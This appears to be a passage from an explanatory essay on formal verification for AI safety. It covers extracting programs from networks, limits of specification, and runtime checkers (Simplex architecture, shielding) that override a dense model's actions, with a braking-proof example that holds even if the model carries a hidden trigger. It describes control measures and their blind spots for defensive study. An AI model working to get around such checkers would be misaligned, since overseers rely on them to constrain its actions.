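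MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. It failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the table of hidden states, or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of separate values. The networks were tiny, and Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. A language model's knowledge is much less tidy, and there may be no short program that reproduces it.

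AI systems have since become far better at writing code and proofs, but extracting algorithms from large networks has progressed more slowly. Somani mentions a recent step by Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), who wrote Python programs that imitate attention patterns in GPT-2-style models. The programs can replace a substantial share of the attention heads with a moderate drop in prediction quality, but they are approximate, and the rest of the network stays neural.

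### Objections about scale and specification

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports writing more verified software but argues that it probably can't replace general AI systems. Explicit code is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks for those tasks and will still have to manage the risks. This seems right for now, since nobody knows how to write an algorithm for giving good medical advice the way we can for addition.

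Specification may be an even harder problem. Dafny could verify the adder because addition has an exact definition, but there is no comparable definition of a harmful answer. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about software applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the lander would land safely. One analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

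Dickson also criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of DNA synthesis machines that work only when given a proof of safety, because predicting what a new virus does to a human body is far beyond current biology. A commenter replied that narrower guarantees are possible, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepted most of its specific points but still thought that more powerful adversaries would make formal methods necessary.

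### Overriding a dense model while it runs

In the repaired Pong tree, one simple rule overrides the rest of the tree in a dangerous region. The same arrangement can work as a compromise when the overridden part is too large to verify. A dense model proposes actions, and a small verified program allows or replaces each one. The guarantee then covers the combined system. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture, and a similar design in reinforcement learning is called shielding.

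Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Once a second, a dense model proposes an acceleration based on camera images. The checker receives the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second, so stopping takes v²/10 metres. The checker calculates what d and v would be one second later if the car followed the proposal. If the car would still have room to stop, the checker allows the proposal. Otherwise, it applies the brakes fully.

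At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 70 metres away and the dense model outputs a constant speed, the car will still have 50 metres left after a second, so the checker allows it. If the model then outputs the same speed again, only 30 metres would remain after another second, so the checker brakes instead. During that second, the car slows to 15 metres per second and travels 17.5 metres. It then has 32.5 metres left and needs 22.5 to stop.

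To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, assume that it has room to stop now, so d is at least v²/10. Any proposal that the checker allows preserves this condition by definition. A second of full braking leaves a distance of

d − v + 2.5,

while the new stopping distance is

(v − 5)²/10 = v²/10 − v + 2.5.

Both have fallen by the same amount, so the car still has room to stop. Below 5 metres per second, it stops within the second and inside its stopping distance. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the dense model proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model has a hidden trigger.

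The checker assumes that the sensors and brakes work as described. If rain reduces the braking to 4 metres per second every second, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres, and the checker may let the car get too close. Designers can assume weaker brakes, but the checker will then also intervene earlier on dry roads. The main loss in performance comes from overriding proposals that would have been safe, which the checker does more often as it allows for more uncertainty.

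A verified surrogate can also limit a dense model's output instead of replacing it. Suppose a verifier has proved that a small steering network stays within 10 degrees of the correct angle over some set of images. The system could use the dense model's angle, but adjust it when needed to stay within 2 degrees of the small network's. The combined system would then stay within 12 degrees of the correct angle on those images. Nobody has to prove that the dense model is within 2 degrees of the surrogate, because the system enforces that limit. However, the limit also restricts the dense model when the dense model is right and the surrogate is wrong. The system also has to run both networks, which would take a lot of compute with a weight-sparse surrogate of comparable ability.

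This design suits properties that a program can check before an action takes effect, as long as a safe alternative is always available. For an AI agent, such properties might include never deleting files outside one folder or never spending more than a fixed amount without approval. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building these checks into secure hardware, so that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine physically cannot act without passing them. They also suggest that the AI could supply a proof that its proposed action is safe, so the checker would only have to verify the proof, which is easier than finding one.

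A checker cannot enforce a property it cannot detect. Deciding whether an answer is honest, or whether advice would help someone build a weapon, may take a model as capable as the one being checked. A checker also cannot supply abilities that the dense model lacks. For example, it can stop a car from hitting an obstacle, but it cannot get the car to its destination if the dense model cannot plan a route.
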